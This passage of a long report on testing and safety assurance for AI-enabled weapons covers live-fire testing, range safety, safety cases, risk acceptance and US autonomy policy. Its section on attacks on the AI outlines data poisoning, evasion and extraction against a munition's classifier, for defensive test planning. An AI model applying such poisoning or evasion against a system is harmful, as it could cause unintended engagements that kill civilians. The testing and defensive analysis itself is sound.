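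A program can therefore plan safety measurements for a live shot, but paragraph 3.4 doesn't require the live-fire organisation to make them, so someone has to request them early. If all the range cameras point at the target truck, nobody will be able to work out afterwards why the munition turned towards a different truck.

Instruction 5000.98 gives live-fire testers one task close to safety work. Lethality tests must collect data for evaluating operational effectiveness, including collateral damage effects "as appropriate". For the example munition, testers could place panels at different distances from the truck and count the fragments that hit them. Commanders would later use the results to decide how far the munition must stay from a school. The words "as appropriate" allow testers to skip this work, but skipping it would be a mistake because they can't produce real fragments without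 detonating a real warhead.

Survivability testers use a mission-based risk assessment to find the mission-critical parts that an attack could affect, while safety engineers start with the functions that could kill someone. The testers could therefore leave out the example munition's helicopter-avoidance program, and nobody would learn whether an enemy jammer disables it. Comparing the testers' list of parts with the engineers' list of functions before testing would take an afternoon and could prevent this omission.

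### Attacks on the AI

Live-fire testing now covers more than bullets and explosives. A note in the same title of the U.S. Code defines "full spectrum" testing as a series of assessments covering both kinetic threats, which strike a system physically, and non-kinetic threats, such as cyber attacks and electromagnetic operations. Instruction 5000.98 requires survivability testing of an offensive weapon if the enemy is expected to actively defend against it. The example munition would face jamming and gunfire, so testers would have to examine its survivability as well as its lethality.

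Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include "counter-AI techniques" and names data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that developers use to train or test a model. Evasion means deceiving a finished model so that it gives wrong answers. The manual defines interrogation as querying an AI system to get information and extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is too broad to separate attacks from ordinary use. In this context, the two terms presumably mean attempts to learn how a model works or what it was trained on.

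Testers must also consider the larger "attack surface", meaning all the places where an enemy could interfere. In addition to the places an enemy could target on a conventional munition, such as its radio and body, the example munition has training images, learned numbers and a camera. Some attacks could therefore happen years before the munition flies, at a company the army has never dealt with.

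Ordinary testing has difficulty finding poisoned data that have also reached the test set, because the classifier will then score well on the pictures that should expose the problem. The independent test set, which live-fire testers must also keep from the developers, gives some protection. The program manager sets up a "trusted agent" with the test organisations to help build and maintain this set. The protection works best if testers collect some of the pictures themselves. If the trusted agent buys them from the developer's supplier, both sets could contain the same tampering.

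An attack on a munition's classifier can make the munition overlook a camouflaged tank, which is a mission failure, or dive at a bus, which is an unintended engagement. A live-fire tester who records only that the munition failed to hit the tank would give both trials the same score, so evaluators should also record what the munition did instead.

Live-fire testers and safety engineers also need to agree on who is responsible for the result, since Nagy's proposal for the Navy excludes deception of a model from system safety. The simplest solution is for the testers to run the attacks and the engineers to add any dangerous behaviour to the hazard record, whatever caused it.

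Instruction 5000.98 also requires testers to evaluate recovery, including how quickly users can resume their mission after an attack. For a poisoned classifier, recovery might mean reinstalling an earlier version. That helps only if the earlier version was not trained on the same bad data, so the army needs to know which images were used to train each version it keeps.

### Preparing for a live shot

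Before the example munition is fired at a truck on a test range, engineers start with a hazard analysis of the test itself, because the people at risk are different from those in combat. They include technicians, camera crews and perhaps drivers on a public road, and the software may be only a week old. For example, the classifier has learned to find trucks, and the test team probably has its own trucks nearby, which the munition could select as targets. The engineers could park them behind a hill, outside the area the munition searches.

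Someone must clear the munition before the test. Instruction 5000.98 requires programs to plan testing for safety certification together with all other testing. The program manager decides which certifications the weapon needs and when, and must include the certifying officials in the test planning team. This avoids a common delay, in which a safety board asks for a measurement after testing has used up the last suitable munition.

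In one current program, safety testing falls between the first flight demonstrations and live fire. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, is paying Anduril and Zone 5 Technologies to develop interceptors that destroy drones. After their first flight demonstrations, both companies received money to refine the prototypes, connect them to existing combat systems and carry out the safety testing required before a live-fire event in summer 2026. Maher (2025) reported in *Anduril and Zone 5 advance DIU counter-drone prototypes* that in September 2025 the companies were still seeking approval for that event.

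**Range limits.** A test range must be large enough to contain the munition even if it malfunctions. The example munition flies at 25 metres a second for half an hour, so with no way to stop it, it could land up to 45 kilometres from its launcher. A circle of that radius covers about 6,400 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware, and few armies could clear that much space for every shot.

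Flight termination makes the area smaller. A safety officer watches the munition's track and, if the munition approaches the boundary, sends a command that ends the flight. The buffer needed is the distance the munition covers before the command takes effect, plus the distance it travels while falling, plus the distance its fragments could fly if the warhead explodes on landing. The table uses invented figures for a munition 300 metres above the ground with a five-second delay.

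| | Motor stops and the munition glides | Controls lock into a steep dive |
|---|---|---|
| Flown during the delay | 125 m | 125 m |
| Travelled on the way down | 2,400 m | 300 m |
| Distance fragments could fly | 300 m | 300 m |
| Buffer needed | 2,825 m | 725 m |

The glide figure assumes that the munition moves eight metres forward for each metre it sinks. The glide lasts 96 seconds, so a tailwind of 10 metres a second would add almost a kilometre. A forced dive is much safer for people beyond the boundary than turning off the motor.

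The termination system needs its own receiver and battery, and the learned programs must have no way to block it. Ideally it also ends the flight if it loses contact with the safety officer for more than a few seconds. This would be a bad rule in combat, where any jammer could bring the munition down, but on a range the army can accept losing one.

In November 2023 the US Air Force deliberately destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missile after something went wrong during a test launch from California, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* (2023). The Minuteman III is far older than today's neural networks, but range safety is also well suited to learned software because it doesn't depend on knowing what caused a problem. Engineers may need weeks to find out why a classifier made a mistake.

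Flight termination can complicate the evidence, however. The extra receiver and battery add weight, so the test munition may fly slightly differently from the one soldiers will use. Testers might also be tempted to leave terminated flights out of the results. Suppose the munition makes 20 clean attacks, and the safety officer ends two other flights because the munition is heading for the boundary. With two failures in 22 flights, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%. If testers count only the 20 completed attacks, they will report a limit about half as high.

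Ordinary parts can also fail on a range. Task & Purpose's *‘One-in-a-million’ malfunction caused Marine artillery round to explode over highway, report finds* describes an accident with a conventional round at a live-fire demonstration at Camp Pendleton, California, in October 2025. California officials had closed the highway at the last minute because of the demonstration. Closing a road protects drivers equally well against a faulty fuze and a classifier error. It is also a better safeguard than trusting the ammunition, because testers could hardly fire enough rounds to confirm a malfunction rate of one in a million.

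### The Oregon fire

In August 2025 an Anduril interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. According to The Daily Upside's summary of a Wall Street Journal report published on 27 November 2025, a mechanical issue damaged the engine of an Anduril uncrewed fighter, also in August. The summary gives no cause for the interceptor's crash.

Blaming AI would also be a guess. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, lists the fire among other malfunctions. It treats Anduril's drones as AI systems because they fly and carry out other tasks autonomously, but that doesn't explain why this one crashed. A loose propeller or a bad autonomous decision can bring down such an aircraft, and a damaged battery can start a fire in either case.

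Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, dismissed the example as absurd. According to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), he argued that the fire covered 0.0002% of the test site and that Camp Pendleton has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons. The percentage is strange, because a 22-acre fire would then imply a site of 11 million acres, about a sixth of Oregon. The figure may refer to the range's airspace, or the decimal point may be misplaced. Either way, the size of the site is not very relevant, because a small fire next to a house is more dangerous than a large one in a desert.

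Luckey's comparison with Camp Pendleton is a better argument. Fires are normal on ranges where people fire weapons into dry grass, so one fire doesn't show that an interceptor is badly designed. But to decide whether the interceptor is unusual, an evaluator would also need to know how many firings and flights there were. With invented numbers for both, if the base had 200 fires in 100,000 firings and the interceptor had one in 50 flights, the interceptor would start fires ten times as often.

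Evaluators should also ask whether the hazard analysis for the test included a fire, and what precautions the team took, such as clearing the grass, waiting for a wetter day or having a fire engine ready. If the analysis predicted a fire of about this size and the crew put it out as planned, the test was arguably a success for range safety. The analysis was poor if nobody had thought of fire, however well the interceptor worked.

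Interceptors that hit their targets make this hazard more common. The U.S. Marine Corps says its counter-drone system for fixed sites has so far relied on non-kinetic methods, and that Anduril has developed a drone called Anvil to add a kinetic option. A kinetic interceptor can send two damaged aircraft to the ground instead of one. If a safety evaluation covered only the AI functions, evaluators could approve the software that finds the hostile drone and overlook the risk that falling wreckage will start a fire in a dry field below.

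### One shot, two results

Suppose testers park two identical army trucks 60 metres apart, both loaded with fuel and ammunition. The operator of the example munition approves an attack on the eastern truck. Dust briefly hides both trucks during the dive, and the munition hits and destroys the western one.

The live-fire testers count this shot as a success because the munition hit a realistic target, the warhead worked, and they can measure the damage equally well on either truck. The safety evaluators count it as a failure because the munition used force against something its operator had not chosen. If the western truck had been a farmer's, someone would probably have died. Both groups are right, so the test report needs two separate results for the shot.

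| What the munition does | Lethality result | Safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the approved truck | Success | No failure observed |
| Destroys an identical truck that nobody approved | Success | Failure |
| Hits the approved truck but does not explode | Failure | Failure, because a live warhead is left on the ground |
| Loses the truck in dust, breaks off and lands in the empty area | No result, because the warhead was not used | The safeguard worked |

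An operational tester would probably also record the last shot as a failed mission. If the program counts only destroyed trucks, its engineers will be under pressure to make the munition less likely to break off, even though breaking off would save the farmer.

The testers could easily have missed the failure. Many lethality tests need only one target, and a munition with only one truck in view can't select the wrong truck. A safety evaluator should ask for a second truck, an old bus or some other object that the munition should not attack. These objects cost little compared with the munition, and the team can reuse any the munition doesn't hit.

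Testers also need to record which programs were running. If an engineer steers the munition by hand to make sure it hits the truck, the shot provides good evidence about the warhead but none about the classifier. Setting off a warhead placed beside the truck measures the damage even more precisely, but it doesn't test the AI either.

### What 20 clean shots can support

Imagine instead that the munition makes 20 live attacks and destroys the approved truck every time. By the zero-failure bound, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

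1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or 13.9%.

This is quite good evidence of lethality. The testers can claim that the munition destroys such a truck in at least 86.1% of attacks in similar conditions. A commander who wants more certainty can send two munitions, which would destroy the truck at least 98% of the time if they fail independently.

The same figure is nearly useless as evidence of safety. An army that fires 2,000 munitions could hit the wrong object 278 times without contradicting the tests. A second munition can make up for a miss, but not for a strike on a bus. A live-fire program can therefore be large enough for its own purpose and still be far too small for evaluating safety.

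The evidence is weaker still if most of the shots gave the munition no chance to make the mistake. If only five of the 20 tests had a second vehicle in view, those five are the only evidence of the munition's ability to choose between vehicles, and the upper limit on its error rate is about 45%.

Bringing the limit down to 1% with live shots alone would take about 300 of them, which is expensive. Testers can get most of the evidence more cheaply by flying the munition with an inert warhead of the same weight, because the classifier should behave the same whether or not the warhead can explode. They can also mount the munition's camera and computer on another aircraft and fly past the trucks repeatedly, although this doesn't test the dive. If 280 inert attacks and 20 live ones all succeed, the combined limit is about 1%, provided the inert flights are representative of live ones. Live shots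 are most valuable for hazards that can only be tested with a real warhead, such as a fuze that fails, fragments that fly too far, or smoke from one explosion that interferes with the next munition's camera.

### Updating the hazard record

After the munition hits the western truck, its engineers reopen the entry for "attacks an object the operator did not approve" in the program's hazard record. The severity stays Catastrophic. They add the shot as evidence that the hazard is real, attach the flight recording and look for the cause. If the munition carried the approval over from one truck to the other, as in the earlier case of the truck hidden by smoke, the same software change would fix it.

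After the software change, testers have to recheck their earlier live-fire and safety results separately. The warhead and fuze are the same, so the damage measurements from earlier shots probably remain valid unless the new software changes the angle or point of impact. However, the safety evaluators' count of clean shots restarts at zero.

Live-fire results also have to reach the safety engineers who keep the hazard record. The instruction's certification paragraph directs the program manager to give testers relevant certification data on request. It doesn't require live-fire results to go back to the safety engineers, although having certifying officials on the planning team makes that more likely. A program's test strategy can require that safety engineers receive the recordings from every live shot, including shots the live-fire testers scored as successes.

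## The safety case and who may accept the remaining risk

By the end of testing, the example munition's program has error counts from withheld pictures, trials with operators and recordings of live shots. An official who probably saw none of this must decide whether soldiers may use the weapon. A safety case, which US texts call an assurance case, connects the results to that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

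A claim in a safety case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the fuze never arms within 100 metres of the launcher". Evidence is what someone measured, proved or observed. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and engineers often leave it out because it seems obvious to them. If a fuze design passed 3,000 trials, the argument must give a reason to think the fuzes tested resemble the ones soldiers will carry.

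### A short case for the classifier

Suppose the operator must approve every attack, and the program claims that no more than 1 in 10,000 of the classifier's proposals will lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle. The program could support that claim with four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No more than 1 proposal in 1,000 is a civilian vehicle | 2,995 independent proposals in tests, none of them wrong | More civilian traffic in the war zone than in the tests |
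| 2. Operators reject at least 90% of wrong proposals | 29 wrong proposals inserted by testers, all rejected | Real errors that are harder to spot than inserted ones |
| 3. The munition attacks only the object the operator approved | Tests and analysis of the code that cancels an approval when the classifier loses the object | A switch to another object that the software does not notice |
| 4. Soldiers use the munition only in conditions like those tested | Training, written limits and a map boundary | An urgent need somewhere else |

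Multiplying the first two limits gives the claimed 1 in 10,000. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the program can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

The second claim is the weakest step. Testers chose the 29 inserted errors and might have used ordinary buses and tractors, but the classifier's own errors will probably involve vehicles that look like tanks in that light and through the camera the operator also uses. If operators catch only half of those errors, 1 in every 2,000 proposals will be wrong and still get through, which is five times the claimed rate.

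Testers can't solve this by showing operators the classifier's real mistakes, because the clean run that supports the first claim didn't produce any. They could instead use mistakes from earlier versions of the classifier, or disguise some buses, and then argue that these resemble the mistakes the final version will make. An official who reads the safety case can at least see this assumption and ask about it, whereas separate test reports wouldn't have required anyone to write it down.

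### The 2025 assurance framework

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), staff from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory propose a process for building such cases. Every case makes the same top claim: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers then break this into smaller claims that suit the system.

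In the first phase, developers describe the mission, the AI components and foreseeable misuse, then decide what evidence each claim needs and who will review it. In the second, they assess the system, fix the problems they find and check the fixes, until the reviewers accept the case. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in service and consists of monitoring, managing changes and reassessing.

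The main reason for a single case is that separate reviews can each pass a system while missing a danger that none of them covers. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts without considering what a deliberately misleading image would make the robot do, while the security team looks only for familiar software weaknesses. Similarly, the example munition's reviews could all miss the danger posed by the bus painted to look like a missile carrier.

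The framework also broadens the definition of a mishap. It omits MIL-STD-882E's condition that the harm be unintentional and includes any undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or the mission. An interceptor's failure to fire at a real missile would therefore count. The foreseen death of a passer-by presumably would too, although the framework does not specify who decides what is undesirable.

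The framework sets no acceptable level of risk, prescribes no method for assessing risk and assigns no roles. Developers set the criteria that others will use to judge their system, so a contractor could write criteria that its classifier already meets. The framework is also a proposal, not a Pentagon rule, and Kapusta and colleagues accept that programs need more detail before they can apply it.

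### British safety cases and US hazard records

The British Ministry of Defence has used safety cases for decades. Under Defence Standard 00-056, contractors supply the safety information and arguments that the ministry needs for its own case. The standard's 2007 edition required the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and to show that the system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. Specifying the environment is useful for learned software, because a classifier that is safe in farmland may be dangerous in a town.

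JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds requirements for AI without replacing the safety rules. It covers a system's whole life, makes senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry, and requires more senior approval for projects with greater ethical risks.

US programs instead build their safety work around a hazard record. Each entry describes a hazard, its causes, the original risk, the safeguards, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and who accepted it. This makes it easy to look up a hazard and see who is dealing with it.

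It is harder to see how the entries affect one another. Suppose the example munition's record has 120 entries, and 40 of them rely on the operator to notice a problem and press abort. Each entry may look reasonable alone, but a jammed radio would disable all 40 safeguards at once. A safety case for the whole munition should expose this shared weakness, because its author has to explain why the safeguards together are enough.

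The two systems differ less than this comparison suggests. British programs also keep hazard logs, and a US program office can order a safety assessment report that brings the hazards together. An evaluator could ask for both the hazard log and the safety argument, and check that every serious hazard in the log appears in the argument.

### Nimrod XV230

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them gather support for a conclusion they have already reached. The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in flight. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped into a compartment with a pipe carrying very hot air.

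BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, supervised by a Ministry of Defence team and with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case should have identified the danger of fuel near the hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified.

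Thirty years without a fire of this kind proved little, because the zero-failure bound still allows for a chance of almost 10% a year. The record was also less relevant than it looked, because engineers had added air-to-air refuelling partway through the Nimrod's service.

Nancy Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people writing a safety case should try to show that the system is unsafe, because people who set out to show that it is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. Someone trying to show that the munition is safe might report the 29 inserted errors that operators caught and never look for pictures that fool both the operator and the classifier.

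Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod team did the work badly, and that people can fill in a hazard record just as complacently. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for risk instead of assuming safety.

The reply is more persuasive about the documents than about the people who write them. A contractor whose payment depends on approval has a reason to stop looking for problems once the case seems complete, whatever the case is called. A program could reduce this problem by paying a separate team to find flaws in the case and publishing its findings beside the argument. For the munition, that team would start with the second claim.

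### Who signs for each level of risk

The risk matrix gives each hazard a level, and Pentagon acquisition policy, to which MIL-STD-882E refers, determines who may accept it.

| Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, the most senior buying official in a military service |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who runs a group of related programs |
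| Medium or Low | The program manager |

The weak claim about the classifier affects who may accept the remaining risk. A civilian death has Catastrophic severity, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 proposals is Remote, so the risk is Serious and a program executive officer may accept it. If reviewers reject the evidence about operators, the program can show only that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000. That probability is Occasional, so the risk is High and the decision goes to the service's acquisition executive. A program that wants to keep the decision at the lower level therefore has a reason to overestimate its operators' performance.

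If operators catch half the errors, the rate is 1 in 2,000, which is still classed as Remote. The same official therefore signs the form, even though the risk is five times higher. The form should show the estimated rate and its uncertainty as well as the level.

All three officials work in acquisition and are responsible for delivering weapons on time and within budget. The representative of the weapon's users, who must agree to High and Serious risks, may also want the weapon soon. After the Nimrod inquiry, the British armed forces made "duty holders", mostly senior commanders, personally responsible for risks to life in the activities they run. A commander knows better than an acquisition official how troops will use the munition, but may be just as eager to have it.

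### The senior review of autonomous weapons

For some autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also requires the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to give approval before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

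Before development, the reviewers examine whether the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. They also check whether the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intends, whether its safeguards limit failures and tampering, whether the test plan is adequate, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they look for results instead of plans and check that operators are trained. The directive also requires system safety under MIL-STD-882E.

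Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

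Small changes to the example munition would move it in and out of these groups.

| Version of the munition | Senior review required? |
|---|---|
| Operator approves every target | No |
| Selects trucks to attack; operator can abort | Yes |
| Selects trucks to attack; nobody can recall it | Yes |
| Intercepts drones attacking an occupied base; operator can abort | No |
| Carries a jammer in place of the warhead and selects radars itself | No |

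The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, because a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot. But it would probably cover Patriot's automatic mode, and Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Some of the best-documented fatal errors therefore involve a kind of weapon that is probably exempt. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the testing and safety rules still apply. Acquisition guidance must also require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

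The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, except for its legal part, in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, in the AGORA database of AI legislation, reproduces a provision drafted to add notification requirements for such waivers to Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Notification would make waivers harder to use routinely, though it wouldn't prevent them.

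### What reopens the decision

Officials accept the risk of one version of a weapon for one kind of use. The directive requires a new senior review if changes in the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures put the weapon outside the earlier approval. Kapusta and colleagues likewise treat retraining as a modification and call for reassessment after major changes.

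It is unclear when retraining passes the directive's threshold. If engineers add winter pictures to the training set, a contractor can argue that the source code is unchanged, while an evaluator can respond that the learned weights are different. The evaluator can add that the operating environment has changed too, since the army presumably wants the pictures because it plans to fight in snow.

The safety case is a more practical way to decide what to redo. Retraining removes the evidence for the first claim and weakens the second, since the new version may make different mistakes. It may leave the third claim intact if the code that cancels approvals has not changed. A new camera affects the first three claims, because it changes what the classifier and operator see and how reliably the software follows an object. Using the same munition in another country affects the first and fourth.

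Frequent updates require a lot of repeated testing. A program that retrains every month and sets a 1-in-1,000 limit for each version needs about 36,000 fresh, independent proposals a year. It could retrain less often, or keep the old version in service until there is enough evidence for the new one.

Some changes happen without an update, so the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires a plan for monitoring weapons in service. Under the directive, the military services must arrange this monitoring with the Pentagon's research and operational testing offices, and the director of operational testing sets standards for collecting data after fielding.

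For the example munition, the simplest measure is how often operators reject a proposal as wrong. If wrong proposals rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, there is a 95% chance that at least one will occur in the next 300 proposals. But this measure includes only the errors that operators notice. When an operator approves an attack on a farmer's truck by mistake, the log records a normal approval and a destroyed truck. To find these errors, someone has to examine the wreck or compare the video with other intelligence, which may be impossible behind enemy lines.

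The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage.

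Six of the 10 officials had identified risks in using their systems operationally. If a target-recognition project found no risks, its assessment was probably not thorough, so this result is less worrying than it may seem.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

Since 2025 the Pentagon has reduced the staff who check weapons independently while trying to field AI faster. War on the Rocks reports that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The services can still test those programs, but they will be testing weapons that their own leaders want to buy.

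The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring, meaning rules the department made for itself rather than laws passed by Congress. The board therefore cannot waive the live-fire law, but it could waive Manual 5000.101, including its safety strategy for AI critical functions. A program could get permission to skip the plan for finding out whether the example munition might attack a bus, even though the law would still require test-firing it at a truck.

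The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. This matters more for officers' targeting tools than for the munition's classifier, which it wouldn't directly affect. The manual doesn't cover many of these tools because it excludes generative AI.

Evaluators can run an existing test in thirty days. Suppose they have 2,995 past targeting problems with known answers, and checking a new model's response to each takes half an hour. That is about 1,500 hours of work, which seven people could finish in 30 eight-hour days. Thirty days would not be enough to collect the problems, establish the right answers and study how officers use the model. The deadline is therefore much more reasonable for an organisation with a large, permanent testing staff.

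The Pentagon doesn't seem to have a safety case for generative AI. According to War on the Rocks, it relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors. The article notes that NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no funding to it.

The GAO found similar problems in a report of 14 October 2026. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

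Counter-drone weapons have separate rules for faster approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum also calls for interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November.

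A service can reasonably skip a duplicate review if the Army has just tested the same interceptor for the same job. It is harder to decide whether a retrained classifier is a material change. Another review may find that nothing has changed, but the service may miss a new error if it skips that review. The memorandum would be safer if a retrained classifier counted as a material change until someone had tested it.

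### The arguments for and against speed

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also kills people. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. The September memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. The principle is sound because an interceptor can't protect anyone until it is fielded.

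Suppose, using invented figures, that drones kill two soldiers a month at bases without the interceptor, and that the interceptor would prevent half of those deaths. Six soldiers would then die during a six-month review whom the interceptor would have saved. If the review might find a fault that would otherwise kill ten people in a friendly helicopter, it is worth the delay only if the chance of finding that fault is above 60%. For a one-month review, the threshold is 10%. This is a much stronger argument for quick reviews than for no review, though it depends on an estimate of the threat.

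Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited what adversaries can now do and lessons from the war with Iran. His examples were autonomous mine hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. He said that different autonomous weapons carry different risks, and that policy should account for those risks and change more often.

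A person probably can't approve each interception in 90 seconds, so his example is a good argument for autonomy. It is a weaker argument for less review, since the review would take place years before the launch. Mine hunting may not need a change to the directive, because the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, though it might apply to a mine hunter that also destroys what it finds.

Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, and was combining autonomous munitions with AI targeting at a pace the directive was not designed for. If the number of weapons grew anywhere near as fast as the budget, the same three reviewers would have far less time for each. Tan argued in July that the directive needs tighter definitions, not a complete overhaul.

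Few critics of the current approach defend slow approval. War on the Rocks says the removal of many old barriers was long overdue, but argues that a 30-day deadline defeats its own purpose if nobody has found out how a model fails, because operators learn not to trust the model and stop using it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". Three Democratic senators wrote on 21 September that agencies may have put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

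An earlier GAO report, described by MeriTalk, suggests that some testing can save time. The auditors compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during design and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for its main acquisition routes largely omitted these practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

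Early testing helps most with faults that are cheap to fix in the design, such as a missing sensor for the fuze. It doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to show that the finished classifier is accurate, so a program that saves months by finding problems sooner could still need a large independent test at the end. That test is the part most exposed to staff cuts and waivers.

### What Congress may change

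By early December 2026 the Pentagon didn't appear to have published the update to Directive 3000.09 that NSPM-11 ordered. Congress was considering its own changes in the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets defence policy.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would write the directive's review process into law. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory rules, so it could not then waive the review. The bill would also require autonomous weapons to have a means of intervention or termination and to keep records of how they selected targets. Engineers would need such records to learn why the example munition chose the western truck.

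A central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses could help detect errors that are too rare to show up in one program. If ten programs each fly 300 missions with similar classifiers, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions might appear in their combined record. The repository would work only if units reported near misses honestly, which they may not do if each report threatens the weapon's approval.

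The same bill would make the testing Director responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of the Director's office by two-thirds. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. Such a command could give testers quick access to troops and equipment, but it would be judging the weapons it was set up to make successful. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is already preparing a similar command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

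The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon but is broader in one respect. It would direct the department to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The updated policies could cover software that ranks buildings as targets, which the directive now excludes when it isn't part of a weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change".

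Neither bill was law in mid-November 2026. The House had passed its version by four votes in July, while the Senate had failed to start debate on its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills would expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress finished it first. The committees would then have to start again under Democratic leadership, and the senior review would remain a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.
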